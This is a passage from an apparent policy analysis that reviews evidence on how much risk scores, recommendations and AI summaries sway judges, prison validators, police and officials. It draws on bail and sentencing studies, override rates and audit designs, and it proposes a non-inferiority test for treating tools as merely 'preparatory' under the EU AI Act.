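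Judges diverted 44% of the defendants recommended for diversion and 16% of those who were not. People with low scores have milder records, and judges would have diverted many of them without the checklist, so the 28-point gap can't all be attributed to it. The 6-point difference at the cut-off is a much better estimate of the recommendation's effect, although it measures incarceration, and diversion can include a short jail term.

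The departures varied with defendants' age and race. Among defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge, young people received sentences about 23% shorter than older people, and Black defendants received sentences about 13% longer than others. The checklist gave 13 points for being under 30 and only 9 for five or more earlier adult incarcerations, so youth counted as a strong sign of danger, whereas judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy. Many of their departures were therefore probably disagreements about what a sentence is for, which a more accurate prediction would not have settled.

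Discretion made a large difference to the outcome, though the estimated size of its effect depends on how full compliance is defined. In one of Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, incarceration would have fallen by 19 points if every defendant with a low score had avoided jail. Other ways of simulating compliance give results ranging from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 5.

The effect also faded. The jump at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods the data are compatible with no jump. The share of recommended diversions that judges granted fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Part of that fall may have occurred because the state raised the cut-off in July 2004 and began to recommend diversion for people with higher scores.

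Judges may have paid attention to the checklist only while it was new and training sessions reminded them of it, or they may have found it unhelpful. The second explanation would be understandable, because the checklist scored 0.58 on the usual measure of predictive performance, barely better than the 0.5 of random guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model from more data, and it reached only 0.59. At Penda's clinics, by contrast, the alerts' influence grew over the first months as the company improved them and coached staff. An estimate from a tool's first year can therefore overstate or understate its later influence.

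### Separating the recommendation from the score

A score gives the judge information about the defendant, and a recommendation adds someone else's view of what the judge should do. Most tools introduce both at once, which makes their effects hard to separate, but Kentucky introduced the score first. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this sequence to study about 131,000 bail decisions from 2011 to 2013.

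After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer telephoned a judge, described the case and could mention whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. These levels came from a checklist with a maximum of 24 points, which McKay (2025) reproduces in *Who decides?*. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and the lack of a verified means of support added one. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high, and judges heard only the level.

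From 8 June 2011, a state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk, and it did not change how officers calculated the score. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a short reason, such as "flight risk".

Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points among defendants at low or moderate risk, from a baseline of 31%, relative to those at high risk. But the law had about 110 sections, and for many minor offences it directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, which would have altered the mix of cases before the judges. Albright dropped those offences from the data. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so the 15 points may include some effect of the risk information as well as the effect of the recommendation.

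Albright separated the two at the line between scores of 13 and 14:

1. After the law, defendants just below the line were 12.7 points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. This gap has three possible sources: the recommendation, the change of label from "high" to "moderate", and a difference in records, because the share of people with an earlier felony conviction jumps from about 40% to 60% at the line.
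2. Before the law, the gap was 6.5 points. The label and the difference in records already existed, but the recommendation did not.
3. Subtracting the second gap from the first leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.

The result is too high if some judges had not heard the risk levels before the law. To estimate how many had, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap at that line was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had used the levels in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9). The label can account for at most 8.1 points at the upper line (6.5/0.8), so the remaining fifth of cases may have inflated the estimate by up to 1.6 points. The effect of the recommendation is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Since 16% of defendants just above the upper line avoided money bail, this is an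 increase of roughly 30% to 40%.

These bounds are less precise than they look. They assume that judges who had ignored the levels would respond to them in the same way as the others, and that judges had used them equally often at both lines. The data also cover less than three months before the law, so each earlier gap has a large sampling error, which the bounds leave out. Albright's second test, on people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, is more convincing. Any judge could tell that these people were low risk, so the label gave no new information, yet release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

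The Commission's draft guidelines treat a specific recommendation as decisive, and the Kentucky results support the view that a recommendation has its own effect. But the risk label alone changed 9.9% of decisions at the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation stayed the same. That is more than the recommendation changed at the upper line. A tool that only sorted people into risk levels would still have had considerable influence.

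### What a mistake costs the judge

Kentucky's recommendation should have changed little if it only passed on information, because most judges had already heard the risk level. Albright argues that it changed the consequences of a mistake for judges. A judge may face public anger for releasing someone who then commits a crime, while nobody can show that a person kept in jail would have behaved well if released. If the law recommended the release, the legislature takes some of the blame.

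In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail if

risk of misconduct > (chance of detention × cost of detention) / cost of a mistake.

Suppose that half of the people who get money bail cannot pay and stay in jail, and that the judge gives each detention a weight of 10 and each release that goes wrong a weight of 25. The judge sets money bail when the risk is above 20% (0.5 × 10/25). If the recommendation takes away a fifth of the blame for a release that goes wrong, its weight falls to 20 and the threshold rises to 25%. Defendants with a risk between 20% and 25% now avoid money bail, although the judge's view of them has not changed.

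The evidence against a purely informational effect is stronger than the evidence that judges were avoiding blame. They may instead have deferred to an elected legislature, or preferred not to explain themselves to the officer on the phone. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) offers a more general model, in which a recommendation acts as a default and departing from it has a downside for the decision-maker, whatever the reason. All these explanations involve something other than the judge's beliefs about the defendant, so the distinction between information and recommendation holds whichever one is right.

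Virginia's separate checklist for sex offences gives some support to the idea that concern about blame influences judges. The checklist could only raise the upper limit of the sentencing guidelines for people with high scores, but after its introduction the incarceration rate for rape fell by 5 percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score made them more comfortable with leniency, because they could point to it if the person offended again.

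Elections should also make mistakes more serious for judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. This fits the theory, but it shows only a change in how often judges agreed with the algorithm, and a judge worried about voters might have detained the same people if no algorithm had flagged them.

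If blame matters, some common measurements will miss part of the influence. Laboratory experiments with crowd workers will miss it because the workers face no blame for releasing a defendant. Asking judges whether a score changed their opinion of the defendant would also miss it, because in Albright's model that opinion stays the same.

### Mistakes in the advice

Accidental errors in official recommendations can serve the same purpose as manipulated advice in an experiment. In Maryland, about 10% of the recommended sentences on guideline worksheets contained calculation errors. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, used these errors to test whether judges followed the recommended number or the facts behind it. The worksheets use arithmetic, not AI, but judges receive the result in the same way as a risk score.

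The logic fits in one equation:

sentence = a + b × correct recommendation + c × error

The coefficient b mixes the influence of the guidelines with the judge's own view of the case, since a serious crime raises both the recommendation and the sentence. The coefficient c avoids this problem if the errors are accidental. If worksheets that overstate the recommendation by ten months lead to sentences three months longer, c is 0.3, and the recommendation itself must have caused the extra months.

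Bushway and colleagues found no evidence that the recommended sentence directly influenced sentences for property offences, which judges see often. Sentences followed both correct and incorrect recommendations more closely for rarer crimes with more complicated sentencing. More tentative results suggest that parole boards later offset some of this influence, so the recommendations may affect time in prison less than they affect the sentence.

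The design assumes that errors are unrelated to the case. But people presumably make more errors on complicated worksheets, and complicated cases may also get unusual sentences. Comparing overstatements with understatements helps, because complexity alone gives no reason to expect higher sentences after overstatements and lower ones after understatements. The design may also underestimate the influence of correct advice. A judge who sees an absurd recommendation will ignore it or have someone redo the calculation, which lowers c even if the judge follows recommendations that look reasonable.

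Child-welfare screeners seem to have noticed many errors in a risk score they were given. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied this score, which helps call screeners decide whether to investigate a report of possible child maltreatment. A technical fault made the system show wrong scores in some cases, and the researchers could work out the correct ones. Screeners changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, but they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

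This result is more encouraging than the one from mammography, where even very experienced radiologists usually followed a wrong grade. Besides the number, screeners had other kinds of evidence in the caller's account and the family's records, whereas the radiologists had to judge the same image as the supposed AI. The fault was also accidental, and accidental errors may be easier to spot than ones researchers design to be plausible.

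Despite this finding, the wrong scores may still have influenced screeners. To measure that influence, researchers would compare reports that had the same correct score but for which screeners saw different scores. Suppose that screeners investigate 45% of reports when they see the correct score of 8, and 55% of similar reports when they see a wrong score of 14. The content effect is then 10 percentage points, even if screeners dismiss most of the wrong scores. The comparison would fail if the fault mainly affected families with incomplete records, because screeners might treat those families differently whatever score they saw.

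Faults are one of the few natural experiments for preparatory tools. A summariser gives no score, so it has no cut-off, but it can leave out a page or stop working for a day. An office that recorded these faults could compare the affected files with similar unaffected ones. Outages have the advantage of usually being unrelated to a file's content, although a backlog that day may delay or rush decisions.

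### Random assignment to judges

Many courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, and differences between judges' results come from the judges. Researchers can use this to test whether overrides are good decisions, despite the selective labels problem.

Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants whom an algorithm recommends detaining. The first judge releases 20, of whom 6 miss court or commit a new offence. The second releases 30, of whom 11 do. The ten additional releases led to five more failures of this kind, a rate of 50%, compared with 30% among the first judge's releases. This calculation assumes that the second judge would also have released the first judge's 20. The assumption fails if judges disagree about whom to release as well as how many, so in practice researchers need more elaborate methods.

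*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) developed such methods for bail decisions. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the number of judges at 62, so the 10% is only about six judges.

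The better judges seem to have made good use of facts that the algorithm lacked. They were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct. In the 2023 version of the paper, the better judges were also less likely to overreact to highly salient events.

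These results measure the quality of overrides, not how much the algorithm influenced the decisions that agreed with it. They still matter for the legal tests, because the British and Californian rules count the authority to depart from an output towards meaningful human involvement. A judge whose overrides are no better than random has that authority and uses it, but defendants don't benefit from it on average.

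### Why some effects are larger

The clearest estimates from Virginia and Kentucky can be compared with a study of US immigration detention that Albright describes. Hausman found in that study that releases fell by half after the immigration agency removed release recommendations from its software.

| Setting and design | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, rollout | Checklist introduced | Jail or prison up 1 point, within chance |
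| Virginia, cut-off | Diversion recommended | Jail or prison down 6 points |
| Kentucky, rollout | Recommendation added, risk level made mandatory | Release without money bail up 15 points |
| Kentucky, cut-off | Recommendation added | Release without money bail up 4.6 to 6.2 points |
| Immigration detention, rollout | Release recommendation removed, scoring changed | Releases down by half |

Part of the gap arises because researchers report Kentucky's effect as a relative change of 30% to 40% and Virginia's as 6 percentage points. At the cut-offs, the two effects are almost the same size in points. Before the checklist, about 21% of eligible defendants in Virginia avoided jail or prison, so a shift of 6 points is a relative increase in leniency of nearly 30%.

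The difference between the two rollouts is real, and the setting explains much of it. Kentucky's law recommended leniency for 90% of defendants at a time when judges granted it to 32%. Nearly all the disagreement was therefore in one direction, so few changes in decisions could cancel each other out. If the policy never pushed a judge the other way, the 15-point change means it reversed about 22% of the decisions that would have gone against it (15/69). The corresponding figure for the Dane County trial is 17%. Kentucky's judges were therefore only slightly more responsive than the judge in Dane County, but they would have disagreed with far more recommendations. The policy changed at least 13% of all decisions in Kentucky, compared with at least 5% in Dane County.

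Kentucky also required judges to give a reason for ignoring the advice. Virginia did not, because a judge who passed over the recommendation for diversion and kept to the ordinary guideline range was still complying with the guidelines. This may be why Virginia's recommendation could lose influence so easily, though no study has compared the two rules directly.

Experience probably matters too. Virginia's main checklist covered drug offences, theft and fraud, which judges know well, and Maryland's judges ignored errors in familiar cases like these. Sex offences made up only 3% of Virginia's felony convictions, and sentences for them were about 34% longer just above the cut-off, compared with 23% for the nonviolent checklist in the same draft. But the form for sex offences raised the upper limit of the guidelines by half, so judges may have been responding to a stronger recommendation.

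Some of the largest figures result from how the effect was measured. The immigration agency changed its scoring and its recommendations at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the fall in releases. Results also depend on which outcome is measured. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found little effect on incarceration in either Kentucky or Virginia. This is compatible with Albright's results, because some people would have paid their bail and stayed out of jail anyway.

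It is hard to judge from courts how much the tool itself affects whether people follow its advice, because courts use similar tools. Most are short checklists that predict poorly and give no reasons, and judges see them alongside a police report. Analysts who worked with a coding agent switched in 60% of disagreements, nearly three times the rate in Kentucky. But the analysts were choosing between methods of analysis, while the judges were deciding whether to jail someone, so the task as well as the tool may explain part of the difference.

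## Override records, review times and what decision-makers report

Most organisations that use advisory software can already look up how often their staff override it, and some can look up how long staff spend on each file. These records cost little to collect, cover every decision and don't require a trial or a natural experiment. Journalists and auditors often cite them as evidence that human oversight has become a formality.

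### Override rates in Catalonia, Spain and Poland

Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate risks such as a prisoner committing another violent offence or breaking the terms of temporary leave. Psychologists, lawyers, educators and social workers code 43 risk factors, such as drug use and lack of family support. The software rates each risk as low, medium or high, and a specially trained staff member, the validator, confirms or changes the rating. The final rating informs decisions on leave and parole.

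*Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) reports that validators changed 3.2% of assessments, a figure taken from a 2021 press article. An official quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* similarly said that validators and the algorithm agree in at least 95% of cases.

It is unclear whether the 3.2% covers all RisCanvi assessments or only the full ones. RisCanvi has a short version with ten factors, whose result follows from a fixed formula. Of 2,514 people released in 2016, 807 had only the short assessment. If the 3.2% includes short assessments in the same proportion, and validators never change those, then they changed about 4.7% of the full ones. Either way, the figure measures changes to the risk level, not to the parole decision, which can go against that level.

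Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. The risk level determines how much police protection she receives. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that police leave the level unchanged 95% of the time, but the figure comes from a 2014 publication and describes an older version of the tool. The Interior Ministry has since revised the questionnaire, and in 2019 it added a scale for lethal violence that can raise the level automatically.

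Eticas also presents the figure as the share of officers who leave the score unchanged, which is a different quantity. If every officer changed one score in twenty, 95% of scores would stay the same even though no officer accepted every score.

VioGén's rules let officers raise the risk level but not lower it. When an officer thinks the software has overestimated the danger, the record will still show agreement.

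From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. Clerks could change the assigned profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases.

### Two prisons with the same override rate

Suppose two prisons each complete 1,000 assessments with a tool like RisCanvi, and validators in each override 30 of them. Suppose also that seeing the level the tool recommends never causes a validator to choose a different one.

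| | Prison A | Prison B |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Validator alone would have chosen another level | 35 | 330 |
| Validator overrides the software | 30 | 30 |
| Software changes the level | 5 | 300 |
| Share of disagreements in which the validator gives way | 14% | 91% |

Both prisons have an override rate of 3%, but the software changes one level in 200 in prison A and almost one in three in prison B. It changes so few in prison A because validators there know the prisoners and would nearly always have reached the same result without the software.

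When the scale has more than two levels, even an override can reflect the software's influence. A validator who would have chosen "low" may see that the software chose "high" and settle on "medium". The log records this as an override, although the software changed the result.

Agreement can also arise because staff influence the output. Most of RisCanvi's factors require judgement, for example on whether a prisoner copes badly with stress. Defence lawyers told Martínez Garay's team that the tool merely justifies decisions that prison staff have already made. The team did not interview enough prison staff to test this claim. If staff choose the codes that produce the risk level they want, they will have little reason to override it. VioGén has the same weakness, since two police officers told the team that practically every item on its questionnaire depends on the officer's own assessment.

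An overall override rate may also hide how often staff override RisCanvi for the prisoners where disagreement matters most. Among 125 people released in 2016 who had both a mental disorder or intellectual disability and a drug or alcohol problem, RisCanvi rated 55% as high-risk for violent reoffending, but only 8% returned to prison for a violent offence within five years. Among people with neither problem, it rated 2.7% as high-risk and 3.4% returned. The Valencian team doubts that staff know how strongly these traits affect the result. A prison service could check the override rate for this group separately, at no extra cost.

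### What would tell the prisons apart

The simplest addition is to have the validator log a judgement before the software shows its result. Staff have to code the risk factors anyway, so recording an overall level at the end would take a few seconds. In a sample of 100 assessments, the validator and the software would disagree on about three or four in prison A and about 33 in prison B.

In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) used this method with a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Crowd workers, data scientists, criminology students and people who use RisCanvi professionally predicted whether released prisoners would return to prison within two years. They then saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. Participants moved towards the algorithm's estimate, and their predictions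 became more accurate. The experiment can't show how far validators move towards the algorithm at work, where their assessment may affect someone's release, but a prison could collect its own staff's judgements before and after they see its estimate.

Auditors can also run a planted-error audit, in which they replace a few outputs with wrong ones and count how many of the errors staff accept. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. A prison service could take 60 closed cases in which experts agree on the correct level, attach a clearly wrong level to each and mix the cases into the validators' queue. If validators gave way as often as in the table, those in prison A would accept about 9 of the errors and those in prison B about 55.

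Such an audit needs careful design:

- The errors should resemble ones the system really makes. Staff will catch absurd ones, and the result will look too good.
- The errors have to be rare. If every tenth output is wrong, staff will start checking more than they usually do. Sixty errors among 6,000 assessments would be 1%.
- Auditors should also count overrides of correct outputs, since a validator who rejected everything would catch every planted error.
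- No planted output may reach a decision about a real person, so auditors need closed files or a way to stop the decision before it takes effect.

Even if staff catch all *n* planted errors, the true rate at which they accept errors could be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 5% for 60 errors.

As with the mammography results, auditors would need to know how often the real system is wrong before they could estimate how many mistakes it causes. But the audit also works for preparatory tools, which have no override rate. For example, auditors could remove one specialist's finding from the summary of a closed benefits file and see whether the official notices.

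The most direct addition is to hide the output from validators in a random sample of cases while the software stores it. Validators would match the hidden level about 96.5% of the time in prison A and 67% in prison B, compared with 97% when they see it. A sample of 200 such assessments in each prison would easily be large enough to detect the 30-point gap in prison B. It would be too small to distinguish prison A's half-point gap from zero, but an authority that only wants to rule out strong influence doesn't need that precision.

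### Seconds per decision

In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software had checked whether Cigna considered each test or procedure acceptable for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed off the refusals in batches.

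The Cigna doctors' review time is much more informative than a low override rate, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors can't have checked the claims individually. It doesn't give the share of decisions the software changed, since a doctor who read every file might have refused most of the same claims. But the British and Californian legal tests depend on who exercised judgement, and whether the doctors would have agreed with the software hardly matters to that.

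Longer review times are harder to interpret, because an official may spend ten minutes reading the AI's summary and none reading the reports behind it. Averages can also mislead. If an official spends five seconds on each of 90 out of 100 files and just over nine minutes on each of the other ten, the average is a minute per file, although the official has barely looked at most of them.

For a summariser, a log of which documents the official opened would be more useful than a record of review time, because it would test the Commission's assumption that officials check the summary. Officials may open a document without reading it, but they can't have checked the summary against a document they never opened.

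### What disagreement costs

People may follow a recommendation they think is wrong because overriding it is risky for them. In the Axios news article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) describes research on this risk in medicine. The main experiment, published in the journal NEJM AI in June 2025, had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

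The participants acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When an AI system had flagged the problem, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% did in the lung cancer case. In both cases, jurors sided with the patient less often when the AI had also missed the problem, although the radiologist's mistake and the harm to the patient were the same.

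The jurors may have been fair, because ignoring a flag can be more careless than missing something nobody pointed out. How careless it is depends on how often the flags are wrong. If 90 of every 100 flags are false alarms, a radiologist who dismisses one is usually right. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the system's error rate, which suggests that they had assumed the AI was more reliable than it was.

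Legal risk also gives radiologists a reason to follow flags they doubt, since dismissing a correct flag may lead to a lawsuit and following a false one leads to an unnecessary scan. Suppose a radiologist thinks 20 of 100 flags are false alarms but orders further scans for 17 of them to be safe. The override rate is 3%, although the AI has changed 17 decisions without changing the radiologist's mind. Only a record of the radiologist's own judgement of each flag would show this.

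This example goes beyond the experiments, which measured jurors' reactions, not doctors' behavior. The study's lead author, Michael Bernstein, worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans and examinations to protect themselves. This is plausible because lay participants in the bail experiments by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues followed the program more when they were paid to agree with it.

The same research group later tested whether a different way of working reduces the blame, in an experiment described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Nearly 300 mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. Hospitals could provide this protection and also measure the AI's influence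 by having radiologists record a finding at the first review, before the AI result appears, but this would take time that many radiologists don't have.

Legal reform could have the opposite effect. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws that shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. If such a law protected doctors who followed a faulty system but not those who wrongly overrode a good one, doctors would have another reason to agree with AI advice.

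Officials face similar pressures even when no jury is involved. Martínez Cristóbal argues that a culture of caution in Spain's public administration, together with automation bias, leads professionals to set aside their own judgement when they use VioGén and RisCanvi, and concludes that human oversight is ineffective in practice. The article draws on legal sources, technical evaluations and institutional documents. These can establish that the pressure exists, but not how many decisions it changes. With VioGén, fear of blame could lead an officer to keep the software's score, which the officer can point to if a woman is attacked, or to raise it to be safe.

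### Asking people whether the AI influenced them

In an experiment that Northcraft and Neale published in 1987, estate agents denied that manipulated listing prices had affected their valuations. They may not have noticed the influence, or they may have noticed it and preferred not to admit it, since a professional is supposed to value the property and not the asking price. Both explanations make their answers equally unreliable as a measure of influence, so an organisation can't simply ask its staff how much they rely on a system. The analysts who worked with a coding agent also seldom mentioned it when they justified their choices.

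Warning people that AI suggestions are biased doesn't seem to stop the suggestions from influencing them. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, describes an experiment in which people wrote essays on contentious issues such as the death penalty while software offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. Their attitudes shifted towards the suggestions, and most did not notice. Telling them about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. Requarth also points out that someone can reject every suggestion and still end up thinking about different questions. Likewise, a fraud flag may lead an official to spend the whole review looking for fraud, even if the official then overrides it.

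However, self-reports are not always wrong. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) measured how influenced people felt separately from how much they actually changed. They had 240 people rank three company shares as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI system and rank them again. The researchers assigned the AI's ranking in advance, regardless of the participant's own. For half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their values and to personal circumstances such as their job, income or household, while the recommendation and the evidence stayed the same.

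To measure change, the researchers added up how many places each share would have to move to turn one ranking into the other:

movement towards the AI = distance before − distance after

If a participant ranks the shares B, A, C and the AI recommends A, B, C, then A and B are each one place apart in the two rankings, so the distance is 2. A participant who then adopts the AI's ranking has moved by 2.

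Of the participants who received personal arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of those who did not, and the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking roughly doubled. Those who received personal arguments also reported feeling more influenced, so on average their reports changed in the right direction. They did not rate the AI as detectably more correct, intelligent or trustworthy than the other participants did.

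Asking staff whether they trusted the AI would therefore have missed the effect, but asking whether it had influenced them would have detected some of it. However, participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7, which doesn't translate into a number of changed decisions. They had also just argued with an AI about shares, and had no professional reputation for independence to protect. Officials may be less candid, particularly if the law makes their independence a condition for lighter regulation.

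### What interviews can still show

Interviews are much more useful for explaining how people use a system than for measuring its influence. In focus groups with Portela and colleagues, professionals rejected fully automated risk assessment but valued the algorithm for training, for making assessments more uniform and for checking difficult cases. If staff consult a tool mainly on difficult cases, its influence will be concentrated there, and a random sample of files may contain too few such cases to detect it.

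Interviews can also uncover reasons that aren't in any log. The head of a forensic unit in Valencia told Martínez Garay's team that forensic assessments for judges include detailed information about the couple that nobody enters into VioGén. Women who report violence are often frightened or in shock, so a forensic assessment a few days later may reach a different result even if the police made no mistake. An auditor who knew only that the two assessments differed might wrongly blame the officer or the software.

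People's reasons for overriding a tool can reveal a problem. One of RisCanvi's creators told AlgorithmWatch that, whatever the tool's output, staff would assess an illiterate Afghan prisoner differently from one who was an industrial engineer. He described this as a safeguard against bias. But education is already one of the tool's 43 factors, so staff who adjust for it may count it twice. Causal analysis of the kind researchers have applied to bail judges could show whether such overrides improve decisions.

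Decision-makers' answers about working conditions are useful because an organisation can check them. Eticas cites a suggestion that police officers become less willing to question VioGén's score as their workload grows. If officers say the same in interviews, the police can compare override rates on busy and quiet days. A lower rate on busy days would suggest that the score has more influence when officers are short of time, provided the cases are similar.

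## Can "preparatory" be given a numerical threshold?

Neither the AI Act nor the Commission's draft guidelines contain a figure for how many decisions a preparatory tool may change. A legislature could set one, and the trials in courts and clinics suggest what a good test would look like. The test below is a proposal that no authority requires. Under the current draft guidelines, passing it would not exempt a system that makes recommendations.

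### A test for low influence

Medical researchers who want to show that a new procedure is not much worse than the old one choose a margin before the trial, which is the largest difference they are willing to accept. The data then have to rule out anything larger. MASAI's researchers did this for cancers that emerged between screenings. The same logic works for influence:

a tool passes if the upper confidence limit for its effect is below the margin.

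The upper confidence limit here is calculated so that it falls below the true effect in only 5% of trials. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the influence is low. If a provider only had to report finding no significant effect, it could test its tool on thirty files and would probably find none. Under this rule, thirty files would give a very high upper limit and the tool would fail.

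The test also needs a quantity that works for summaries as well as recommendations. The share of decisions changed is closest to the wording of the Act, but a trial usually gives only a wide range for it. The rise in agreement is more practical. A summary recommends nothing, but someone who doesn't know the decisions can read each stored summary and record whether it favours or counts against the claim. If 73% of decisions go the way the summary leans when officials see it, and 70% when they don't, the rise is 3 points. Summaries that lean neither way need a separate comparison of refusal rates.

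As in the lender's example, the total share of decisions changed equals the rise in agreement plus twice the share that move against the output. If a provider claims to change fewer than 5% of decisions but cannot rule out that 1% moved against the output, it must therefore show that agreement rose by less than 3 percentage points.

The trial should count cases from the moment the tool first acts on them. If a sorting tool sets aside 200 of 1,000 applications and officials decide only the other 800, a trial that starts with the 800 will miss the tool's main effect. Officials should have their normal workload, and each should see the tool's output for either every case or none, because habits carry over from one file to the next.

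### How many files the test needs

The number of files in each group is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (m − d)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the agreement rates without and with the output, m is the margin and d is the true rise, p₁ − p₀. The figure 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% test, and 0.842 gives the trial 80% power, meaning that a tool with a true rise of d passes four times out of five. With a baseline agreement of 70%, the formula gives these numbers:

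| Margin | True rise | Files per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0 | 1,040 |
| 5 points | 2 points | 2,800 |
| 3 points | 0 | 2,900 |
| 2 points | 0 | 6,500 |
| 2 points | 1 point | 25,700 |

The last row shows that a tool with a small real influence needs a very large trial to pass a strict margin. A margin of zero cannot be tested, because no finite number of files can rule out every effect above zero. If the Court of Justice read recital 53 as requiring no impact at all on the substance of a decision, a statistical test could never confirm an exemption. A test could confirm one only if the Court relied on the recital's other phrase, "very low".

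These numbers are for trials that randomize individual files. If a trial randomizes officials instead, with each official deciding 50 files and a correlation of 0.05 between decisions by the same official, the required sample is 3.45 times as large (the design effect). The smallest trial in the table then needs about 3,600 files and 72 officials per group.

The Dane County trial shows roughly how a real result would fare. It has 1,891 cases, close to the number in the smallest trial in the table, and Ben-Michael and colleagues report a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 9.5 points for the rise in agreement. The one-sided upper limit is 8.9 points, so the assessment could not pass a 5-point margin. But the data don't show that its influence exceeds 5 points either, since the one-sided lower limit is 2.3. It would pass with a 10-point margin.

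### Does the type of output predict its influence?

The kind of output an AI gives only partly predicts how much it influences decisions, so a measured test is still needed. In Kentucky, the recommendation had an effect beyond that of the risk level. But in Dane County, the specific recommendation probably changed only 5% to 9% of decisions. In the Swedish mammography trial, the score came with no treatment recommendation, yet it removed the second reader for about 92% of women. The coding agent had a much larger direct effect on the analysts' early choices than on their final recommendation.

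The draft guidelines treat ranking and triage as high-risk, which deals with some of this. They are weaker on outputs that organise or condense a case. In its examples for courts, the European Commission classes a system that extracts the facts of a claim and clusters them with similar cases as preparatory. It places a system that reconstructs a chronology from the evidence outside the high-risk category altogether, on the ground that the system does not evaluate the material. Yet a chronology has to leave events out, and a judge who finds a claim in a cluster of forty similar ones may decide it like the others before noticing how it differs. The Commission seems aware of the problem elsewhere, since it warns that software that summarises or selects the key arguments from a court transcript may still count as high-risk.

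Experiments on summaries suggest that this warning applies more widely. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on publicly debated health issues. They randomly varied whether the page had an AI summary, whether the summary appeared at the top or in the middle, and whether it emphasised benefits or harms. Compared with people who saw no summary, those whose summary emphasised benefits were more favourable by about a quarter of a standard deviation (the typical spread of answers), and those whose summary emphasised harms were less favourable by about the same amount.

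Whether people saw a summary mattered more than where it appeared on the page. Putting it at the top instead of in the middle moved attitudes 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations closer to the summary, but had no detectable effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. A summary in the middle still shifted attitudes by roughly 0.2 standard deviations. So moving an official's summary below the original documents would probably reduce its influence without removing it.

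A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation can be enough to exceed a 5-point margin. Suppose officials approve a claim when their impression of it is above some cut-off, and impressions follow a bell curve. A favourable shift of this size would raise the approval rate from 50% to about 60%, or from 10% to just over 15%. But the estimate comes from members of the public reading one-sided summaries. Officials deciding claims may respond differently, and a balanced summary should have a smaller effect.

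A distorted summary can have a much larger effect. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either product reviews or language models' summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The researchers chose summaries that changed the framing drastically, such as from negative to positive, so the 32-point gap doesn't measure the effect of a typical summary.

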